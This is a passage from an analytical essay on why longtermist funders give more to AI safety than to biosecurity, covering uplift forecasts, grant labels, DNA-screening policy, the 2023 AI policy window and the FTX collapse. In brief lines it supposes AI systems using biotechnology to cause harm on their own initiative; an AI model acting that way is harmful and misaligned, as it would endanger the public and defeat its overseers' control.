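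The panel still thought uplift would matter if it appeared. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the panel's median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. But the panel didn't expect this soon, and predicted a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Its members also disagreed widely about the risk. The middle half of their first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a change in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% means very little.

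These forecasts are also about much smaller disasters than those that worry longtermists. Gregory Lewis's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 8,000 times as many deaths as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If AI mainly helps amateurs make known pathogens, it could greatly increase the risk of the smaller disaster while hardly affecting the risk of extinction. Longtermists have more reason to worry about new pathogens, but there is less evidence that AI would help people make them. A model that matches the best human designers on a two-hour RNA task may still be far from able to replace the specialists in a weapons programme.

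Even less evidence exists about AI systems using biology to cause harm on their own initiative. Tests of knowledge and design might show that a system could do this, but not that it would. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for biology excludes this danger. If the danger is large, more of the biological risk runs through AI than trials with human novices can show.

### How much of AI's lead is relabelling

Donors may count the testing of AI models for dangerous biological abilities as AI safety, even when biosecurity specialists do the work. If so, part of AI's lead in funding comes from labels. SecureBio is a good place to look for this, since it works on AI tests as well as on detecting pathogens. Open Philanthropy's published lists of grants for AI and for biosecurity include five to SecureBio:

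| Grant to SecureBio | Label | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Biosecurity | $4,000,000 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | Biosecurity | $3,430,000 |
| Pathogen Early Warning Project | Biosecurity | $570,000 |
| AI benchmark improvements | AI | $37,000 |
| AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard | AI | $18,548 |

The two AI grants add up to about $56,000, which is less than 1% of SecureBio's total and 0.2% of the $27.9 million across the 25 grants on the AI list. The same 0.2% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025 would be about $700,000. Moving that amount to biosecurity would lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding from 5.4 to 5.3.

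Grants that cover several risks could make the effect larger. Open Philanthropy labelled $2.3 million for Global Shield and $580,000 for Good Ancestors Policy as AI, although both grants were for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. Counting both grants and the SecureBio grants as biosecurity raises the share to about 11%. That share of the 2025 AI commitments would be $37 million, and moving it to biosecurity would cut the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding to about 3.1. This estimate is much too generous to biosecurity, because some of the advocacy presumably concerns AI. The list of 25 grants may also be unrepresentative. The 2025 gap would disappear only if Coefficient Giving had mislabelled $143 million, or 41% of its AI commitments.

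The labels can also err in the other direction. SecureBio can spend general support on any of its work, so some of the $4 million listed under biosecurity may have paid for AI tests. Donors' accounts also omit the tests that Anthropic runs and funds itself. Relabelling probably explains a small part of the funding gap, and certainly not most of it.

The argument may have more effect on how people describe their work. The Transformative AI Fund and 80,000 Hours now support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, so an applicant with a plan for detecting pathogens has a reason to present it as a response to AI, even if the plan would have been just as useful in 2019. No one can tell from grant records how often this happens.

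### Risks that need no AI

State weapons programmes employ specialists, so they gain little from a chatbot that coaches amateurs. They could still use AI to work faster, and some scientists may already be doing so. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked users whose research could support the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, says they involved state-backed research groups. Research that could support a weapon may have another purpose, so these cases don't prove that any government was building one. A state that loses access to Claude can continue its research without it.

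Laboratory accidents don't require an attacker. Parry and colleagues' 0.3% includes accidental releases, so filters that look for malicious requests can't address all of it. AI might indirectly increase the risk of accidents by making research cheaper and faster, which would lead to more experiments that could go wrong, but preventing accidents still depends on what happens inside laboratories.

Mirror bacteria are another danger that could come from scientists who mean no harm. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals listed them separately from the dangers of AI, as an example of catastrophic risks from "even well-intentioned actors." Scientists publicised this danger without waiting for AI to make it urgent, and the agreements needed to prevent it have little to do with AI.

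The same call says biosecurity is more pressing because "AI could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons" and because AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology in harmful ways." The argument for treating AI safety as biosecurity rests on the same premises, but Coefficient Giving concluded that it should spend more on biosecurity, and sooner. It expected to give more than $100 million in 2026, a figure it had passed by September.

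### Why the argument can favour biosecurity

Coefficient Giving's conclusion makes sense because physical defences don't depend on where a pathogen comes from. A respirator protects its wearer equally well whether an amateur, a government or an AI system released the virus, and whether the release was deliberate or accidental. (Mirror bacteria are a partial exception because they might also infect crops and animals, which respirators can't protect.) Safeguards on AI models reduce only the part of the risk that involves those models.

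Suppose AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, as the experts' answers imply. A stockpile of respirators that would prevent a tenth of the harm from any epidemic is then worth five times as much. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the benefit of solving the problem rises by the same factor, and so does the good done by the next dollar if nothing else changes. The increase is smaller if AI also makes attackers better at getting around the defences.

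Safeguards could remove most of that increase. In the influenza example, the experts expected them to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would make the stockpile only a third more valuable than at the baseline. A donor who trusts AI companies to control their models has a good reason to fund that work and leave respirators to others. But these safeguards included keeping the most capable models' weights private, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's restrictions. They also included legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, which is ordinary biosecurity work, so AI safety would deserve only part of the credit.

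A lot of AI safety research has little to do with this kind of misuse. Teaching a model to pursue its developers' goals could stop it from starting a pandemic itself, but a perfectly obedient model might still help a malicious user. A donor who gives to AI safety to prevent pandemics would need to choose projects such as misuse filters, protection against theft of model weights, or tests for dangerous biological capabilities. The argument gives little support for counting all AI safety spending as biosecurity.

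The argument also came too late to explain why biosecurity fell behind. Longtermist funding for biosecurity seems to have been weak from 2020 to 2023, and at the end of 2024 a review still described the evidence on AI and biological risk as immature. Some donors may have acted on the worry before there was much evidence for it, since researchers were already studying chatbots and biological weapons in 2023, but by then AI funding had been ahead for several years.

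The argument fits the later growth in biosecurity funding better. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments grew fast in 2025 and 2026, as companies introduced safeguards and the tests became harder to dismiss. AI commitments grew at about the same rate, so concern about AI-enabled pandemics may have kept biosecurity from falling further behind, but biosecurity hasn't caught up yet.

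## The 2023 opening in AI policy and how winnable each field looked

Congress did not enact most of the White House's pandemic plan in 2021 and 2022, while governments took up AI safety within months in 2023. A longtermist choosing where policy work would achieve the most might have concluded that AI had become the easier field, even if their view of the risks had not changed.

The political scientist John Kingdon devised a model of why governments act on some problems and ignore others for years. It has three streams that mostly flow separately. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see something as a problem the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes long before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and who holds office. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide,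 a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who use the window to push their proposals through.

### From the pause letter to the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT had already made AI a public concern when the first big campaign began. On March 22, 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. A week later, the institute Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that Bengio, its founder and one of the world's most cited computer scientists, had signed. No leading lab announced a pause, but the letter also contained more modest requests that were easier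 for governments to adopt, such as outside audits, new regulators and tracking of large computing clusters.

In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, used the pandemic to argue for work on AI, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that AI needed guardrails before it caught people off guard too. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

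President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, published as *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023). Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Two days later, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test new models. These events came just over seven months after the pause letter.

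### Sprint or pace?

Longtermists had to decide how hard to push on AI policy during the 2023 opening. Before that year's Meta Coordination Forum, its organisers sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that the answers came from experts whom the centre's experienced staff know well, and that they had answered quickly.

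The organisers asked whether the field should "sprint" and spend its resources fast because the next year or two offered unusual leverage, or pace itself because leverage would stay high for 5 to 10 years. About five respondents thought the next few months were a high-leverage time for policy. Another four or five thought the same of the next one or two years for AI safety as a whole. About eight preferred pacing.

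Those who wanted to sprint pointed to short timelines, the British summit, the coming US election and the chance to set the terms of the debate. Some expected more resources to arrive later, so they saw less need to save existing ones, and some thought influence gained early would remain useful. Those who preferred to pace themselves expected AI to develop more gradually and other policy windows to open. They also thought the field was immature and that some of its projects would become easier to make progress on with time.

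Suppose a dollar of advocacy achieves something only while a policy window is open. Saving it for the next window makes sense if the chance of another window, multiplied by the ratio of the good a dollar would do then to the good it would do now, is greater than one. With a 60% chance of another window, the saved dollar would have to do about 1.7 times as much good. Someone who expected transformative AI within five years would put the chance of a useful second window much lower, so the disagreement over whether to spend or save was partly about timelines.

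Political will did fade, as the organisers had suggested it might. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. But another federal opening came in 2026, as some who wanted to pace themselves had expected.

The organisers also asked how much of EA's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, telling respondents to assume it was already getting 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One respondent leaned towards 25% because the latest spending didn't seem very useful, while another thought 50% was reasonable. EA leaders in a separate survey that August wanted 47% of the movement's work to serve AI safety, but three of them worried that resources were shifting too heavily towards it.

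The 2023 opening in AI policy got longtermists seriously discussing whether to go "all in" on AI. Its effect on their spending is harder to see, since Open Philanthropy's published AI grants fell that year.

### DNA screening and the AI order

Biosecurity advocates had their own proposals, and one of them, screening DNA orders, had been ready for years. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, so a careless supplier could mail someone the pieces of a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checking that the customer is legitimate.

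A US advisory board drew attention to this step in 2006, and the health department issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, which found that most suppliers were complying. It also pointed out that the government could give the rest a strong incentive by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Officials began revising the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse and restarted it in August 2020, well before the 2023 opening in AI policy. The revised guidance came out in 2023 and was still voluntary.

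Biden's AI order then made the 2015 idea federal policy. The order required officials to write a screening framework and required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. The White House science office published the framework the following April as OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It applied only to federally funded buyers, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that they make up about three-quarters of American customers.

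In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) use Kingdon's model to explain this progress. COVID-19 and fears about AI-designed weapons made the problem visible, voluntary industry practices had produced a workable policy, and the politics were unusually favourable because both parties and many suppliers supported rules. They count 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. Fourteen of the 18 were reports, letters, bills and similar documents, so the count measures interest better than achievement. Six of them came before Biden's AI order.

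Because the framework depended on the AI order, Trump left its legal standing in doubt when he revoked the order. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, for sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum length to 50, making it harder to evade screening by ordering a dangerous sequence in short pieces. Nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed without any sign of a new version.

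AI companies helped revive the subject. That same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for a law requiring screening. The White House issued its replacement policy on November 5, fifteen months late. It takes full effect in October 2027, so the 50-nucleotide limit will arrive about a year later than under Biden's plan.

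The new version is stricter in other respects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a federal standards agency will test the screening software, and that laboratory machines that print DNA may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. People who don't take federal research money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Bipartisan bills in both chambers could close that gap, but Congress hasn't passed either.

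Other countries have moved slowly too. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt a binding law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

### Dangerous research and the Pandemic Agreement

US rules on dangerous pathogen research followed a similar path. In 2024, Biden's officials wrote a policy that combined two review systems, one for research that others might misuse and one for work that could make pathogens more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

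The replacement came in July 2026. It ends federal funding for research in the United States that makes biological agents more dangerous in defined ways, and for some research abroad. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational work, including the design of new agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves an "entity of concern". Instead, a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology. For a longtermist, the policy may address a fairly small part of the problem, since Toby Ord attributed little of the risk he estimated from engineered pandemics to accidents in this kind of research.

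The largest international effort was the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. Members promised to prevent outbreaks better and share vaccines more fairly. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not vote. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. It takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it, and even then the WHO will have no power to order a country to change its laws.

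### Was AI policy easier to win?

The table shows what had become of the main measures by early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | What it requires now |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Nothing; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | Nothing; the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
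| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| Trump's order on advanced AI | June 2026 | Nothing of developers; their part is voluntary |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Nothing by law; companies made voluntary commitments |
| **Biosecurity** | | |
| DNA screening framework | April 2024 | Nothing; a new policy replaced it |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | Nothing until 60 countries ratify it |
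| Dangerous research policy | July 2026 | Limits on what federal money can support |
| DNA screening policy | November 2026 | Federally funded buyers must use approved suppliers, in full from October 2027 |

California came close to enacting a stricter AI law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In New York, Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which covers AI, and introduced a bill on DNA screening, but only the RAISE Act has become law.

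AI policy has a clearer lead over biosecurity in Europe. The European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, while the EU's law on DNA screening is still a proposal. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, so the 2023 opening strengthened a law that was already in progress.

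The second opening has so far produced mostly voluntary measures in Washington. Under Trump's June 2026 order, companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so not every measure has been voluntary.

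The White House accord followed on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments are close to some of the pause letter's requests, but no statute requires the companies to keep their promises.

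In 2023 it was reasonable to think AI policy was more tractable than biosecurity policy. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a policy window that raised the chance of success from 10% to 30% would triple the value of the next dollar, but only while the window lasted. Three years later, AI has only a small advantage in binding US rules. It has state laws that apply to private companies, which biosecurity mostly lacks, but few federal rules with penalties like those in biosecurity.

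People working on DNA screening can also describe what winning would look like. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers still get DNA cheaply and easily. Equivalent targets are hard to write for AI, because the technology changes every few months and nobody agrees on what would prove a system safe. An advocate of AI policy could reply that a 1% reduction in a much larger risk may be worth more than a complete victory over one route to a pandemic, but longtermists could have made that argument about scale before 2023.

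### Money that came before the window

Longtermist donors had spent years preparing for governments to take an interest in AI. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later moved to Biden's White House and then to RAND. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth more than $600 million in 2021, two years before it published the pause letter. On this view, the 2023 opening amplified a shift towards AI that donors had already begun.

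Two investigations by Brendan Bordelon of Politico support that account. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That December, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* reported that RAND had helped draft the order after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny and his colleagues look very much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

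Critics told Bordelon that these advisers were drawing Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related complaint, that policy interest in existential risk from AI has outgrown the philosophical arguments for it. Neither complaint is about biosecurity, which AI advocates do not appear to have crowded out of Washington. DNA screening advanced in 2023 through the AI order, and Horizon placed biosecurity fellows as well.

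Earlier funding can't fully explain the 2023 opening in AI policy, however. EA donors spent about as much on biosecurity as on AI between 2017 and 2019. In 2021, biosecurity advocates had a detailed plan and a real pandemic to point to, but they still failed to get most of what they wanted from Congress. Donors could pay for proposals and for people to promote them, but their money didn't create ChatGPT and couldn't make politicians want to hear more about pandemics.

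The 2023 window also fits the funding figures poorly. AI funding was already well ahead of biosecurity funding in 2020 and 2021. The rise in 2024 came at about the right time, but that year's total may include little policy work. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments then doubled in 2025, although Trump had revoked Biden's order at the start of that year.

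## Few funders, and the collapse of FTX

When a few donors supply most of a field's money, its budget depends on their beliefs and wealth. In 2022 most longtermist money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple, and from Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's main fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI in its first months. That November, FTX collapsed and the fund shut down within days. Biosecurity lost a larger share of its funding than AI did, but AI had pulled ahead before Bankman-Fried's money arrived.

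### How one donor can outweigh the rest

Suppose one donor supplies 80% of the money and gives AI five dollars for every dollar it gives biosecurity, while everyone else divides the remaining 20% evenly between the two causes. Overall, AI gets about 3.3 times as much as biosecurity. If all the small donors abandoned AI and gave only to biosecurity, the ratio would fall to 2. If instead only the large donor changed, giving AI two dollars rather than five for every dollar to biosecurity, the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

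A large donor can also cancel out the choices of smaller ones. If it thinks a project should have $10 million and another donor gives $2 million, it can give $8 million and spend the remaining $2 million elsewhere. The smaller donor has then in effect paid for whatever the large one wanted to fund next. In a 2024 discussion of Open Philanthropy's plans, a commenter complained that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant to an AI safety project by exactly the amount the project expected from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The commenter later withdrew part of the story because nobody had broken a promise. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that a funder shouldn't fully offset other people's grants after agreeing to support something. But a researcher whose grant had shrunk this way thought it was perfectly reasonable, since he had no use for more money.

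Donors' wealth can change for reasons unrelated to the causes they fund. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. The assets had regained half of that loss by March 2024. Berger also noted that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants. Tuna and Moskovitz control the money, and they had recently become more involved in the decisions.

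### The Future Fund's grants

The FTX Future Fund made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, between late February and mid-June 2022, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Leopold and colleagues, 2022). It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and approved most of what they recommended. It also invited applications from anyone for three weeks, and its staff chose some projects themselves.

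| Who chose the grants | AI | Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | $11 million (60 grants) | $1 million (11 grants) |
| Staff, from the open call | $5 million (15 grants) | $12 million (16 grants) |
| Staff, from their own search | $5 million (1 grant) | $18 million (3 grants) |
| Total | $20 million (76 grants) | $30 million (30 grants) |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the totals because the fund rounded its figures.)

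A third of the biosecurity money was a single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. A longtermist who worries mainly about engineered pathogens might not count all of that. Without the HelixNano investment, the two fields received the same amount.

The regrantors favoured AI over biosecurity by eleven to one, while the fund's own staff, a smaller group, gave biosecurity about three times as much as AI. The regrantors may have left biosecurity to the staff, or found few biosecurity projects small enough for their budgets. Still, these grants offer little evidence that biosecurity would have flourished if more people had controlled the money.

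Beckstead and colleagues had hoped the fund's open call would turn up projects they would otherwise have missed. It did so in biosecurity but fell short of their hopes in other areas. Biosecurity grants went to work on better protective equipment, ways to sterilise pathogens and strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons. One regrantor read a law student's paper on that treaty and recommended paying its author, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down a law firm's offer.

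### Guarding Against Pandemics and the Flynn campaign

Bankman-Fried also funded political work. His younger brother Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for pandemic preparedness money. Lee Harris of The American Prospect thought the brothers' lobbying might be the reason if Congress provided the full amount, but Congress provided little of it. The brothers then turned to a California ballot measure and a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), according to a report from the news site Puck quoted by Election Law Blog.

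The ballot measure would have taxed personal income above $5 million an additional 0.75% for ten years and spent the proceeds on detecting and preventing pandemics. Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research, sent Guarding Against Pandemics $12 million in late 2021 and early 2022, and the group passed the same amount to the campaign, according to state filings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million.

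The super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent most heavily on Carrick Flynn, who ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy as a research affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and had also worked on biosecurity. But he called pandemic prevention his first priority, perhaps because in 2022 it was much easier to explain to voters than AI risk. By late April the super PAC had spent more than $7 million on him. No other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside spending that year, according to OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022).

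Flynn lost on May 17 with 13,052 votes, half as many as the winner. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) put the committee's spending for him at more than $11 million, which is over $800 per vote. The money made Flynn famous, but it also made its source a campaign issue. OPB's article is about why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about the seat.

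### What the collapse removed

The Future Fund's leaders resigned on November 10, 2022, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that another Bankman-Fried foundation had paused the remaining two-thirds of a $5 million grant to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats. Some recipients had already hired people or made plans that depended on the promised money.

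The collapse also embarrassed people who had taken FTX money. The Independent Institute, a think tank hostile to the cause, quotes The Washington Post's finding that "numerous leaders in pandemic-preparedness had received funds from FTX funders" or were seeking them. Stanford University took down its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant for ideas to prevent the next pandemic, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*.

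In Washington, Bankman-Fried had risen from obscurity to become the second-biggest Democratic donor of the midterm elections, and Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that his money and influence were gone by the end of the week. This probably hurt pandemic advocates more than AI advocates, because his brother's lobbying group and the best-known candidate he backed had both campaigned on pandemics. AI advocates' success with governments in 2023 suggests that FTX's collapse did them little lasting political damage, although ChatGPT may have offset whatever damage there was.

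But much of the political effort had failed before FTX collapsed. Flynn had lost six months earlier, and Congress had already left most of the White House's preparedness plan unfunded. The Californian campaign deliberately submitted its signatures a day late that summer, which moved the vote from 2022 to 2024. KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* links the postponement to voters' worries about inflation.

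The measure's backers said after the collapse that they had not been relying on FTX, but the Washington Examiner's *California pandemic ballot initiative teetering thanks to Sam Bankman-Fried fraud verdict* treated Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023 as a serious obstacle. KFF Health News' *Children’s Health, Pandemic Readiness Measures Scrapped From Calif. Ballot* reported that the backers withdrew the measure in June 2024 in return for changes through the legislature. FTX's collapse may have weakened their position in those talks, but a tax increase could have failed anyway.

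### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and had never received any from it. But the same day, Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and EA community building. It would have to turn down more projects because the Future Fund's former grantees would now apply to it and its own assets had shrunk. During the pause, it kept its existing promises and still made some grants that were urgent and clearly good enough.

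A reader argued that Open Philanthropy should instead spend more for a year or so. The reader said its usual complaint about a shortage of good projects no longer applied, because many projects had just lost their funding and people it trusted had already vetted them. Another reader replied that the Future Fund had vetted the projects when money was plentiful, and that some wouldn't deserve support now that it was scarce.

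The pause lasted until about the end of December. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how Open Philanthropy had set its new standard. Each team leader ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged these lists into one, mostly deferring to the team leaders but adding his own judgement. He also included some grants by FTX-linked funders for comparison. Staff then divided the list into tiers. From then on, Open Philanthropy would fund anything as good as a tier 4 grant, and would fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate.

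By value, about 40% of its own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have qualified outright, and about 70% would have qualified if every tier 5 grant met the conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. He concluded that there were now better uses for the money that had gone to the other 45%, though he hadn't concluded that those grants were bad. He expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder.

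Karnofsky gave no separate figures for AI and biosecurity, so the higher bar could have affected them unequally. To make the merged list, somebody had to judge whether, say, a respirator project was worth more than an AI safety course, and that judgment was mostly a few people's intuition. Karnofsky left the chief executive's job in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time.

The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for growing again slightly favoured AI. Berger said that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut the money it expected to be available for catastrophic risks by more than half, which under logarithmic returns makes the next dollar more than twice as valuable. That reason applied to both fields, but Berger gave two more that applied only to AI: governments had become willing to act, and rapid progress had persuaded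 him that the stakes were higher. Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could do so without lowering its new funding bar.

Open Philanthropy didn't have the staff to do this quickly. Its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff running those programmes had only doubled. Its published grants for AI and biosecurity grew far less, which means much of the growth must have gone to community building or to unpublished grants. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. In the 2024 discussion, a reader called its AI spending far too conservative for anyone with short timelines, and an employee answered that the main limit was a shortage of qualified people to hire. The fall in its published AI grants in 2023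 may therefore be due as much to understaffing as to FTX's collapse.

### Which field lost more

The collapse of FTX could change the balance between the two fields because biosecurity lost a larger share of its money than AI did. The Future Fund's grants up to June 2022 and Open Philanthropy's estimated giving for that year total about $92 million for AI and $50 million for biosecurity. The Future Fund supplied 22% of the AI money and 60% of the biosecurity money. If returns are logarithmic, losing the Future Fund made the next dollar 1.3 times as valuable in AI and 2.5 times as valuable in biosecurity. Excluding the HelixNano investment, biosecurity's loss is 50%, still more than twice AI's.

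By the same figures, Bankman-Fried had narrowed the gap. Open Philanthropy alone gave AI about 3.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2022, but the ratio was 1.8 with the Future Fund included. In 2023, without the Future Fund, the ratio was about 2.3. These ratios are rough, because the average used for Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants could hide a sharp fall or rise after the pause.

Both fields also lost money they had been counting on. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) puts the lost future funding at several hundred million dollars a year. If the Future Fund had kept spending in the same proportions, at $300 million a year, biosecurity would have received about $68 million and AI $45 million. With Open Philanthropy's grants included, the two fields would have had nearly equal funding in 2023.

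But those proportions might not have lasted. The regrantors had spent only $31 million of the $100 million or more set aside for them. If they had spent the remaining $69 million or so the same way, AI would have gained another $24 million and biosecurity about $2 million, which would have put AI ahead within the Future Fund too. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the fund's leaders resigned, and if the fund had survived, it might well have turned towards AI as others did.

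The collapse of FTX in November 2022 also can't explain why biosecurity funding fell behind AI funding in the first place. AI grants were already two or three times as large as biosecurity grants in 2020 and 2021, before the Future Fund existed. Losing the fund mostly returned biosecurity to where it had been in 2021, and is a better explanation for why it stayed there.

### Who replaced the money

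AI safety had more potential funders than biosecurity. Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023. Two specialised in AI and none in biosecurity, while two funded longtermist projects in general and one supported charities that help other charities. They were small, and four of them together planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, knew of perhaps $20 million to $100 million in extra donations that AI safety might receive in 2024. The low estimate equals the total the Future Fund had given to AI by June 2022.

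The Survival and Flourishing Fund also grew, from about $18 million in 2022 to an expected $30 million to $42 million in 2023. Its 2025 round shows what a donor of this kind can do to the balance. An analyst sorted the 89 organisations it recommended that year by looking at their websites and their recent work:

| Cause | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
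| Everything else | $2.3 million | 7% |

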